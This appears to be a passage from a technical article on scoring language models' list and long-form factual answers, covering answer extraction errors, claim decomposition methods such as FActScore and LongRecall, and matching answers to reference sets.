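Most wrong entries are probably names that appear in the text but don't answer the question, such as Spain in the Messi response. Barali and Paudel cite an audit by Qian (2026) of names that a model extracted from reports on cyber threats. An estimated 65.6% of the false positives were background mentions, and only 1.2% had no support in the report.

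Rules can extract the wrong answer because they ignore meaning. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) gives the example "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls", from which a rule took 2 as the answer instead of 9. Language models do better, but can miss a correction within a response. In *LogicSkills* (2026), the one clear error among 100 extractions occurred when a response revised part of its answer midway and the extractor kept the old version.

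Models that reason before answering may mention many names that they later reject, and the extractor can mistake these for answers. An evaluator should delete the reasoning before extraction, as *SEPAL* (2026) does. *SEPAL* also tests its extractor on explanations that use "yes" or "no" without giving either as the answer.

An evaluator needs a consistent policy for extracting hedged names, such as Newell's Old Boys in the previous section's example. If the evaluator extracts some and skips others, two models with the same knowledge and caution can get different scores.

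### Split and joined answers

An extractor can also find the right text but split it in the wrong place. The river Sava flows through or along four countries: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia. If the extractor splits "Bosnia and Herzegovina" at "and", a response that correctly names all four countries becomes a list of five entries. If "Bosnia" then matches the reference answer and "Herzegovina" matches nothing, precision falls to 4/5 and F1 to 0.889. A later step that merges synonyms may repair this, but it can't easily separate two answers that the extractor joined.

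*HUGO-CS* (2026) found splitting in a larger extraction task. The project used a language model to collect experiments from papers on cold spray, a method of coating surfaces with metal powder. For one paper, the model produced twelve records because it separated strength and hardness measurements from the same experiments. The extra records contained correct values, so checking only the values would not have revealed the error.

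Parsers can also join text that should stay separate. ListQA's first pattern, as printed, extends the last item to the end of the response, so a closing sentence becomes part of the last answer, and the judge model has to recognize the name inside it.

### Answers outside the expected format

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports one of the largest recorded extraction failures, on BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks. BenchHub's creators asked models to put the final answer in a LaTeX box. Extraction failed for 97.99% of the Korean responses from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. Because the instruction was the same in both languages, the creators first attributed the gap partly to weaker ability in Korean.

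But many of the Korean responses did contain an answer. The researchers added rules for common Korean phrasings, such as the equivalent of "the correct answer is B", and rescored every response. Gemma's failure rate dropped to 1.14%. In another table in the paper, however, 43.40% of Gemma's Korean responses still had neither a box nor an answer that the rules could read, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

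Rescoring barely changed the ranking of the 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new results. Gemma accounted for most of the difference, so a high rank correlation can hide a large error in one model's score. The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two. The others gave no answer, repeated the options or contained irrelevant explanations. These were multiple-choice, yes-or-no and short-answer questions, and a parser can go wrong in more ways when the answer is a list.

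Failures on this scale are unusual. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used rules to extract answers from 345,600 multiple-choice responses and found no readable option in 1.5% of them, with little variation between languages. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks, in part by rescoring stored responses with a different extractor. The median effect across the affected models was 1.3 percentage points, but one model's score changed by 79.7 points.

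Extractors that miss answers in an unexpected format can also exaggerate the gains from training. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after they were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the extractor read only boxed answers, one model's accuracy on 500 school science questions rose by 30.6 points after training. On the same responses, the gain was 9.8 points with an extractor that also read answers stated in the text, and 1.0 with a third extractor. The original model had often given the same answer in a sentence, and training had taught it to use the box. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics came from format, but almost none did for a 32-billion-parameter pair.

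ListQA penalizes misplaced answers on purpose, which is why the basketball response in the previous section got no credit for the facts after its list. In defense of the rule, the prompt prescribes a layout, and following it is part of what ListQA tests. A program that reads the list would also miss facts placed after it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also publish separate format and Relaxed-Recall scores, so readers can see where a model lost points.

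The objection is that the main score, an F1 based on a judge model's verdicts, then depends on layout as well as knowledge. Ministral 3 14B had a format score of 76.2% on questions that called for a plain list, but 3.8% on those that also asked for details. Its F1 on the second group was 2.6%, and we can't tell from that number alone how much the model knew. Layout is unlikely to be the main reason for such low scores, though. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave the smaller Ministral 3 8B the Wikipedia page with the answers and kept the same layout rules, its F1 on these questions rose from 1.7% to 41.1%.

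The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was designed to measure format, so they replaced the original parsers with one language-model extractor and judge. For a test of knowledge, an evaluator should do the same and report format separately.

### Measured error rates

Language-model extractors usually extract short answers correctly. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), human annotators checked a set of extractors built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and found them 95–99% accurate, depending on the task. The *LogicSkills* check found 98–99% accuracy. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), GPT-5.4 extracted facts from text generated from structured data. Its results matched those of a program that read the data directly in 93% of 43,200 cases.

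An extractor is more likely to make an error on a list than on a single answer. If it extracts each answer correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it extracts all k answers correctly with probability p^k. At 98% per answer, it extracts a list of ten without error only 82% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when an extractor stops early, so this is only a rough guide.

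Direct measurements on lists are rarer, and most concern documents instead of chatbot responses. In *HUGO-CS*, people found 80 experiments in a sample of papers and the language model found 77, of which 69 matched, giving a precision of 89.6% and a recall of 86.3%. Many of the missed experiments appeared only in figures, which the model couldn't see, so recall on plain text would probably be higher. Barali and Paudel's result is less encouraging, since about a third of their lists were too long even when the request stated no number. But their models had to decide what counts as a request or a skill, which is harder than finding the names of football clubs.

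### Finding and reducing the errors

If the extractor must copy a passage for each entry, searching the response for that passage, as the previous section described, catches invented names. It doesn't catch Spain, which is in the response, and it would miss about half of the padding in Barali and Paudel's study. Comparing each entry with its quotation catches some silent corrections, such as "Inter Miami" next to a passage that has "Inter Milan". Neither check finds answers that the extractor missed.

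**Hiding the reference set** prevents the extractor from copying answers from it. Lyu withheld more when using language models to check the rule-based extractor. These models received the question, its options and one response, but not the correct answer, the tested model's name or any other extractor's result. Even without the reference set, an extractor can still use its own knowledge to correct mistakes in responses to easy questions.

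**Plant known answers.** An evaluator can choose a list of answers first, write a response around it and check whether the extractor recovers the list. Zhang and colleagues built their long business documents this way, so they knew every value before the document existed. For list questions, the planted responses should include:

- lists of 5, 20 and 100 answers, to find where the extractor starts to drop some
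- plausible wrong answers, such as Inter Milan, to reveal silent corrections
- names that the response rejects, doubts or mentions in passing
- names that contain "and" or a comma
- answers before, after and outside the main list
- a response with no answer at all

Planted responses contain only the problems their author thought of, and they tend to be tidier than real responses. If a language model writes the prose, someone also needs to check that the model used the planted names.

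An evaluator can run two extractors and read the responses on which they disagree. In Lyu's study, two language models gave the same reading for 98.2% of 2,719 responses, and a third settled the rest. All three were Claude models, though, and related models may make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't prove that a reading is right. Zhang and colleagues used systems from different families for this reason.

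When extractors return lists, comparing the number of entries is a useful first check. *Peerify* (2026) ran several extractors on the same peer reviews of scientific papers, and one Gemma model returned 2,464 claims while Qwen3-4B returned 923. The difference could come from omissions, padding or different criteria for what counts as one claim, and someone has to read the output to find out which.

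The second extractor should also read every response. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, a language model reread only the responses that the rules had marked wrong. This restored credit for correct answers in unusual formats, but it couldn't remove credit that the rules had given by mistake. The researchers found only a handful of such cases. On list questions, where most responses are partly right, rereading only the low scores would push the average up.

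**Hand audits need large samples.** A person who reads the whole response can find every kind of error, but a small sample can't show that errors are rare. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, a clinician checked ten extracted facts and found that the quoted passage supported each one. According to the study, this result only rules out an extractor that is right less than about 70% of the time. An extractor that is right 90% of the time would pass the same check 35% of the time (0.9^10). As a rule of thumb, n checks without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes around 300 error-free checks.

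The choice of sample also limits what an audit can find. The clinician saw only facts that the system had extracted and kept, so the check measured precision and couldn't find missing facts. BenchHub examined only responses where extraction had failed, which reveals missed answers but not incorrectly extracted ones. For lists, the sample should be complete responses chosen at random, and the auditor should write down the answers in each one before looking at the extractor's list.

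An evaluator can use the same sample to correct the average score. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* does this with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

corrected average = automatic average over all responses + (hand-checked average − automatic average) over the sample

Suppose the automatic F1 averages 0.60 over 2,000 responses. On a random sample of 100 of them, it averages 0.58, while careful extraction by hand gives 0.61. Adding the difference of 0.03 to the full average gives a corrected average of 0.63. This correction is uncertain, especially with a small sample, and it doesn't fix individual scores. Each tested model also needs its own sample, because an extractor that works well on one model's responses may make more errors on another's.

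## Answers that are statements rather than names

Names, dates and numbers are mostly separate items, so evaluators rarely disagree about how many a response contains. A question such as "What are the effects of ibuprofen?" calls for statements, which have no natural unit. The evaluator has to decide how finely to split the text, and that decision changes the number of items and therefore the precision.

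Suppose a response reads: "Ibuprofen reduces pain, fever and inflammation, and it cures bacterial infections." Only the last claim is wrong.

| Split | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts | It reduces pain, fever and inflammation. | It cures bacterial infections. | 1/2 |
| Four facts | It reduces pain. It reduces fever. It reduces inflammation. | It cures bacterial infections. | 3/4 |

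Both ways of splitting the same response are defensible. Where it is split also matters. If "reduces inflammation and cures bacterial infections" were counted as one fact, the evaluator would mark it wrong, and the response would lose credit for the half that is true.

Recall has the same problem, because someone also has to split the reference set into facts. If pain, fever and inflammation are separate entries, a response that mentions only pain covers one of the three, but it covers none if they form a single entry.

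### FActScore

An influential early solution was to split the text as finely as possible. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, defined an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They considered whole sentences too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and scored the responses in two steps:

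1. **Split.** A language model drafted a list of atomic facts for each biography, and human annotators corrected it.
2. **Check.** Other annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

The score for one response is:

FActScore = number of supported facts / number of atomic facts

ChatGPT gave about 35 facts per biography and averaged 58.3%. The older InstructGPT averaged 42.5%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. An automated version that used retrieval and a language model estimated these averages with an error below 2%. The three systems are long out of date, but many later evaluations split and check text in the same way.

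FActScore measures only precision, so a response that states one correct fact and nothing else scores 100%. It also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and its score would drop to 50.0% if those refusals counted as zero.

Every fact also has the same weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong year of approval. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared normal responses with altered ones in which the key information was missing or wrong. Scores from FActScore and a similar recall measure changed less than scores from measures that gave more weight to the facts that answer the question.

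### How the split changes the score

The most direct test of splitting is to split the same text into claims in different ways. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split 6,000 existing biographies, written by 12 models about 500 people, in seven ways. The table shows FActScores, in percent, for four of these. Alpaca 13B is an early open model.

| Splitting method | Facts per biography | Average of 12 models | GPT-4 | Alpaca 13B |
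|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with coarse examples | 20.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 35.1 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 |
| Prompt with very fine examples | 43.5 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 38.9 |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 30.0 |

The coarsest and finest prompts give the same average score, although the finest produces twice as many facts. But with the finer split, GPT-4 scores lower and Alpaca scores higher, so GPT-4's lead shrinks from 19.7 points to 12.2. Because the split affects models differently, an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a constant to every score.

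The examples in the prompt mattered more than the instructions. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced 32.9 and 32.6 facts per biography and average scores of 34.9% and 35.3%. New examples, which Wanner and colleagues had split by hand into the smallest units they could, raised the number of facts to 43.5. Anyone comparing scores with an earlier study should therefore reuse its examples as well as its instructions.

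Some of the differences come from splitting errors. The parser, for instance, turned a mention of "civil rights" into the fact "Rights are civil". The researchers checked each fact against its source sentence, which supported 86% of the parser's facts and 94–98% of those from the prompts. Removing the unsupported facts raised the average with FActScore's prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%.

Wanner and colleagues also use the number of supported facts per biography to measure the quality of a split. This rewards thorough splitting methods, but probably also those that repeat a fact in slightly different words. *DecMetrics* (2025) measures completeness separately, by estimating whether the facts together cover the original text.

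A very short fact taken from a response can lose context and change meaning. "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults in short courses" might become "Ibuprofen is safe", which the response never claimed. Names can also become ambiguous. "Clay Matthews had 91.5 sacks" is true of only one of the two football players in the first section.

*Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding just enough context for a fact to make sense by itself. This made verification more precise for biographies of people with ambiguous names. Adding more context brings back the original problem, because a fact with several details fails if any one of them is wrong. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also concludes that neither extreme is ideal, but it tests a different remedy, which keeps the short facts and rechecks each one with the full claim as context.

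**Trivial and repeated facts.** Statements nobody would dispute can also raise a response's precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored over 80%.

Their remedy is a filter between splitting and checking. It selects the set of facts with the highest total weight, but never two facts of which one implies the other. If a response says that Michael Collins was a pilot and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, only one of these counts. The weight of a fact depends on how surprising it is:

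weight = −log P(fact | obvious statements)

P is a model's estimate of how likely the fact is, given statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "Biden is a person". If a fact follows from these, P is close to 1 and the weight is close to 0. The filter also stops a model from getting credit by covering every possibility. A response that says a coin lands both heads and tails gets 0, whereas checking "heads" and "tails" separately would give it 50%.

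### Recall against a set of reference facts

Counting supported facts can give a rough measure of recall without a reference set. Wei and colleagues proposed this in 2024, with a target number of facts, K:

recall = min(number of supported facts / K, 1)

One measure gives full recall to an answer with at least K true claims, where K is the median number of claims that a group of models generated. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that the right number depends on the question and the detail requested, and can't be inferred from model behavior. If K were 10, an answer to a question about ibuprofen's effects would earn full recall for ten true statements about the drug's history. The measure also doesn't show which facts are missing.

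A set of reference facts solves both problems, but matching works differently than it does with names. If a response's "Barcelona" matches the reference answer, the same match counts toward both precision and recall. Statements can be related in one direction only. "Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers" implies "Ibuprofen can harm the stomach", but the second statement doesn't imply the first. Precision and recall therefore need separate counts:

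precision = response facts that follow from the reference / all response facts

recall = reference facts that follow from the response / all reference facts

Suppose the reference answer is "ibuprofen can cause ulcers" and the response is "ibuprofen can harm the stomach." Precision is 1/1 because the response is correct, but recall is 0/1 because the response is too vague to cover the reference fact.

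In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measure both precision and recall with a benchmark called BeQu. They prompt a model to list every fact it can about a subject as triples such as (ibuprofen, treats, fever), so the tested model splits its own answer into separate statements. The reference for each subject comes from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. For precision, a search finds the ten passages most relevant to each of the model's triples, and a judge model labels the triple as supported by them, contradicted by them or neither. For recall, the judge model checks whether a triple from the reference follows from the tested model's complete list.

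The judge, Gemma 4 26B, agreed with human labels 83% of the time on 200 triples, 100 for each direction. It had the highest agreement of the seven models tested. The sample size gives a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Such a judge can still reveal large differences. GPT-5 Nano had a precision of 82.7% and a recall of 8.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash had 39.3% and 34.9%. Mislabeling one triple in six is unlikely to explain differences that large. But the F1 scores of the top two models, GPT-5.4 (0.378) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.370), are too close to rank them. Giordano and Razniewski treat the two as tied because repeated runs varied by more than the difference.

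### LongRecall

A judge that compares every reference fact with every response fact needs many calls, and a judge that sees everything at once can lose track. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, narrow down the comparisons first:

1. **Decompose.** The program splits the response at the same level of detail as the reference. If the reference is a list of names with supporting text, each name and its support form one fact. If it is divided into sentences, so is the response. A language model then replaces words such as "he" with the name they refer to.
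2. **Narrow the candidates.** For each reference fact, the program selects the few response facts with the most similar wording.
3. **Verify.** A language model decides whether one of these candidates, or several together, imply the reference fact. If they do, the fact counts as covered. If not, the program repeats steps 2 and 3 with candidates that are similar in meaning instead of wording.

One of their example questions is which directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The reference answer includes Federico Fellini and Ingmar Bergman. The response calls Fellini only "Il Maestro" and discusses Bergman's son, "Bergman Jr.", so a text search would miss Fellini and wrongly count Ingmar Bergman. The last step is meant to resolve both cases.

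The table shows each method's F1 score for deciding whether a response covers a reference fact, not the F1 of the responses themselves. QAMPARI and RoMQA have lists of names with supporting text, while ExpertQA has statements from paragraphs on specialist subjects.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the wording | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| One prompt with all the facts, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
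| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The three stages did much better than one long prompt with the same language model. Given the single prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the response. But even the best version reached only 0.55 on ExpertQA. Statements without a name to compare are much harder to match than names.

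Most of the errors came from the last step, judging whether there was a match. In 50 difficult cases from each dataset, Ardestani and colleagues found no harmful splitting errors. Narrowing the candidates lost a correct match in 2–4% of cases. Gemini wrongly accepted a match in 28% of cases, for example when the response left out a required year. Qwen did so in only 6–14%, but it rejected more correct matches, up to 12% on ExpertQA.

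These figures have two weaknesses. The labels that counted as correct came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They agreed closely with the researchers' own labels, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.82–0.87, but the researchers compared only 80 pairs per dataset. The test cases also seem to have included only pairs that at least one method had matched, so the figures would leave out any matches that every method missed.

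### Three ways to find missing facts

Often nobody has written a reference set, but relevant documents are available. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, designed three metrics for this case. Each one sorts the relevant facts in the documents into those that the response covers and those that it leaves out:

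comprehensiveness = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

The first metric splits the response and the documents into atomic statements, removes those that aren't relevant to the question, and asks a language model which statements imply which others. A document statement counts as covered if a chain of implications leads to it from the response. Statements that imply each other count as one, which removes repetition. This takes many comparisons. With r statements in the response and d in the documents, the number is:

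2 × r × d + d × (d − 1)

For 20 response statements and 60 document statements, that is 5,940.

The second metric turns the facts into questions, such as "Which organs can ibuprofen harm?" A language model answers each question from the response and from each document, then compares only the answers to the same question. This needs fewer comparisons, and the model has more context when it writes the answers.

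The third metric uses a single prompt. The language model receives the question, the documents and the response, and returns the covered and missing facts directly.

Dejl and colleagues tested the metrics on responses to questions whose source texts contradict each other. They knew how much of the conflicting information each response included, so they could check whether the scores were consistent with that amount. The best single-prompt version was consistent 85% of the time and the best question-based version 81%. The first metric did worse than both. The question-based metric depended less on the choice of language model, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across five models, compared with 4.4 for the single prompt.

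This seems to contradict LongRecall, where the single prompt did badly, but the task there was to link individual facts in two long lists. The labels used by Dejl and colleagues show only which of the conflicting claims a response included, so a metric can pass their test while misjudging many individual facts. The single prompt also did worse on the dataset with longer texts, where the question-based metric significantly outperformed it for three of the five models. A single prompt is probably good enough for a rough score on a short text, but less so for a long list of facts.

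The metrics also show how much the size of the units affects recall. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the responses of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.71 with the question-based metric and 0.83 with the single prompt. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the question-based score is lower because the questions cover more of the small details in the documents. The ranking of the five models was more stable than their scores, since the two metrics agreed on which models were the most and least complete.

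### Weights and checklists

Even a good list of reference facts treats them as equally important and independent. Jafari and colleagues give each fact a weight, based on a judge model's ratings of its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic:

weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all reference facts

Suppose the reference facts are three side effects of ibuprofen, with a weight of 1 for serious bleeding and 0.25 for each of two minor effects. A response that mentions only the bleeding has an ordinary recall of 1/3 and a weighted recall of 1/1.5, or 0.67. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) handles dependence between claims by arranging them in a hierarchy. A wrong main claim scores zero even if its supporting claims are correct.

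Another solution is to fix the units before reading any response. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, do this for 11 professional tasks, such as summarizing legal cases and writing clinical notes. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task. The one for legal summaries has 26 items, including the remedy that the plaintiff seeks. One language model extracts what the response says about each item, and another compares this with the same item in a human-written reference. If the checklist has n items:

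precision = items where the reference contains everything the response says / n

recall = items where the response contains everything the reference says / n

An evaluator could use items such as "uses", "common side effects" and "who should not take it" as the units for the ibuprofen question. Splitting a sentence more finely would then not change the number of units. But each item is all or nothing, so a response that lists five side effects and gets one wrong loses precision for the entire item.

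This strictness probably contributed to the low scores. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of 26.8%, although models wrote something relevant for over 67% of the checklist items. These results are from 2025 and the models are now old, but the gap shows why counting the topics a response mentions is a poor substitute for checking what it says about them. The automatic steps were fairly reliable. The extractor, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 of 90.1% against GPT-4o's extractions, and two judge models agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81–0.89 on the four tasks tested.

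### GAMUT

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* that the facts in a complete answer rarely form a flat list. For example, two good answers about which dishes use an ingredient can name different dishes, and an answer about how an object reached its modern form can give all the correct steps in the wrong order. However, judge models are more consistent with simple yes-or-no checks than with complicated structures.

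Their benchmark, GAMUT, uses both. At the first level, a rubric describes the structure of a good answer with five types of item. Fixed rules then turn it into a second level of simple checks. For the ibuprofen question, the result could look like this:

| Type of item | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | It is an anti-inflammatory drug. | one |
| Strict list, with every entry required | It reduces pain, fever and inflammation. | one for each entry |
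| Flexible list, with no particular entry required | Common side effects | "names at least two of the following", plus less important checks for further entries |
| Process | It blocks an enzyme, which reduces the production of substances that cause pain. | one for each step, plus one for the order |
| Relationship | It can weaken the protective effect of aspirin on the heart. | one for the other drug, plus one for each aspect of the connection |

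Each check belongs to one of three levels of importance. If a required flexible list has seven dishes, an answer that names two passes the most important check. Each additional dish earns extra credit through its own check at the next level down. Lists with more than seven entries use a few higher thresholds instead of these separate checks, to keep the number of minor checks small.

A judge model marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. With M, P, S and C for the numbers of each, the score for one level of importance is:

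score = (M + 0.5 × P − 2 × C) / (M + P + S + 2 × C)

A response that meets three checks, partly meets one and misses one scores 3.5/5, or 0.70. If it contradicts the last check instead of missing it, the score falls to 1.5/6, or 0.25. The total score weights the three levels at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

GAMUT has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, with an average of 15 checks per question. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%, so most of its failures were omissions.

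Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions need more than single facts, and conclude that a flat list would be wrong for all of these. This is somewhat overstated, because the 98% includes strict lists, which their own rules turn into one independent check per entry. Flexible lists, which a flat list of required facts can't express, still appear in 86% of the questions.

As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, and their scores differed by at most 1.8 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also researched and drafted the rubrics, which human annotators then revised. If the drafts favored facts that Gemini models tend to mention, changing the judge wouldn't reveal it.

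GAMUT also does little to discourage over-listing. Naming a dish outside the list of seven does not affect the score, and an invented side effect of ibuprofen would lower the score only if it contradicted one of the checks. To find invented answers, an evaluator would still have to split the rest of the response into facts and verify them against a source.

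## Merging synonyms and matching a response to the reference set

Extraction turns the Messi response into the names Barcelona, Barça, PSG and Inter Miami. The reference set contains the Argentina national team, FC Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. Only Inter Miami is spelled the same in both lists. Before computing a score, an evaluator has to work out which names refer to the same team, merge the duplicates and match the remaining names against the reference answers. Constrained generation avoids most of this work by forcing the tested model to write standard names, but few commercial models allow it.

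### Comparing two names

The simplest test is to apply text normalization, which removes differences that don't affect meaning, and check whether the two names are then identical. For KnowledgeBerg, Zhang and colleagues replace variant forms of a character with a standard one, convert letters to lower case, collapse repeated spaces and delete punctuation at the end of a name. "inter miami." then matches "Inter Miami". Normalization rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can't match "PSG" with "Paris Saint-Germain".

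An alias list lets an evaluator recognize different names for the same answer. A common source is Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database where each entry has a main name and a list of alternatives. The evaluator looks up the entry for each reference answer and accepts any name in it. These lists have gaps, and some names belong to more than one entry. "Inter" usually means Inter Milan, but a response about Messi might use it for Inter Miami.

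Looser tests accept names that are similar. One checks whether the answer appears inside the reference text. Another, token F1, counts shared words. Its precision is the fraction of the answer's words that are in the reference, and its recall is the fraction of the reference's words that are in the answer. The formula is the same as for lists, but it compares the words of two names instead of the members of two sets.

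| Answer | Reference | Same answer? | Answer found inside reference? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSG | Paris Saint-Germain | yes | no | 0 |
| RATP Group | RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens) | yes | no | 0.25 |
| Paris | RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens) | no | yes, in "Parisiens" | 0 |
| Joseph Biden | Joe Biden | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 2021 | Jan 20, 2021 | no, the day is missing | yes | 0.5 |
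| marble | Tuckahoe marble | depends on the question | yes | 0.67 |

Neither test separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Searching inside the reference accepts "Paris" and rejects "RATP Group", the same mistake that El Hamdani and colleagues found with string similarity. Token F1 scores "RATP Group" higher than "Paris", but a cutoff low enough to accept "RATP Group" would also accept "2021". Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) give the two Biden examples in *PEDANTS* and point out that they have the same token F1, although one answer is right and the other wrong.

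Token F1 also depends on how wordy an answer is. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, demonstrate this on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations. If the reference answer is "Sweden", the response "Sweden" scores 1, but "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 because only one of its four words is in the reference. They then gave the same model, GPT-4o mini, three different instructions for answering:

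| Instructions | Average token F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the SimpleMem paper | 18.7% |
| Prompt from the LoCoMo paper | 36.1% |
| Prompt asking for terse answers | 52.9% |

Changing only the wording of the prompt caused the 34-point swing. Extracting short names first removes much of this problem for list questions, but an extractor that returns "the French club PSG" for one model and "PSG" for another would reintroduce it.

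### Trained classifiers and judge models

An alternative to a fixed cutoff is to learn from examples how much overlap each kind of question needs. PEDANTS was an influential attempt at this when judge models were still expensive. Li and colleagues adapted seven rules from quiz competitions, whose organizers have had to settle disputes over answers for decades. Under the rules, well-known aliases count as correct, dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation, and sharing many words doesn't by itself make two answers equivalent.

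PEDANTS applies the rules in two steps. Small classifiers first predict the type of question (such as "who" or "when") and which rule applies. A final classifier then combines these predictions with the words of the question and both answers, and the token precision, recall and F1 between the answers. It can learn to accept a partial match between two names for a "who" question but not between two dates for a "when" question. All the classifiers use logistic regression, a simple statistical method that runs quickly on an ordinary computer.

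Such a classifier learns patterns in words but little about the world. "Joseph Biden" and "Jill Biden" each share only the word "Biden" with "Joe Biden", and the question type is the same. Unless the training examples covered these names, the classifier has no basis for accepting "Joseph Biden" and rejecting "Jill Biden".

A judge model will usually accept "Joe" as a match for "Joseph". *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared exact match, token F1 and judge models with human verdicts on 1,288 answers to 161 questions. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.22, token F1 with a cutoff of 0.5 at 0.40, and the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.85. Exact match did poorly partly because it rejected answers with trivial differences, such as "93.5%" when the reference was "93.5".

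People don't fully agree on which answers are equivalent either. Li and colleagues had two annotators apply their rules to 6,626 answers that were worded differently from the reference. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.75. Even expert judges change their minds about equivalence. One clue on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* asked for a fiber-optic instrument that surgeons use to look inside a patient. The expected answer was "laparoscope", and the judges first rejected "endoscope" but later accepted it.

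### Answers that are more or less specific

An evaluator needs to look at the question to decide whether a less specific answer matches the reference. Suppose a question asks what a building is made of, and the reference answer is "Tuckahoe marble". "Marble" is true and may be all the asker wanted, but it isn't enough if the question asks for the kind of marble. The quiz rules in PEDANTS also depend on the question. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands and the expected answer is France, "Europe" is wrong, but it would be right if the question were about continents.

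A response that is more specific than the reference carries a different risk. If the reference is "marble" and the response is "Carrara marble", most rules would accept the response because it implies the reference answer. But if the stone came from somewhere else, the response contains a false detail that a grader can't detect from the reference alone.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give ListQA's judge model a long prompt with examples of such cases, and some of the examples conflict. One accepts "Malia Obama" with a birthday added, though the reference has only the name. Another rejects "New England Patriots" with the right years because the response adds Super Bowl wins and other statistics, which the judge can't check against the reference. For numbers, the prompt requires accuracy to the last significant figure, so "115k" and "124k" match "120k" but "113k" doesn't. A later example, however,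 accepts a height of 1.75 for a reference of 1.73 meters. Two judge models may follow different examples and so grade the same response differently.

In a list, one general answer can cover several reference answers. If the reference set contains North Korea and South Korea and the response includes "Korea", an evaluator could give credit for both, one or neither. Credit for one is a reasonable compromise if "Korea" clearly refers to a single country, but the evaluator should choose the rule before reading any responses.

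### Merging repeated answers

In the Messi example, both Barcelona and Barça match the reference answer FC Barcelona. An evaluator who counts each matching name separately gets four hits for four reference answers and calculates a recall of 4/4, even though the response omits Argentina.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every name that matches any reference answer | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1 |
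| Use each reference answer once, without merging | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Merge repeats, then use each reference answer once | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.857 |

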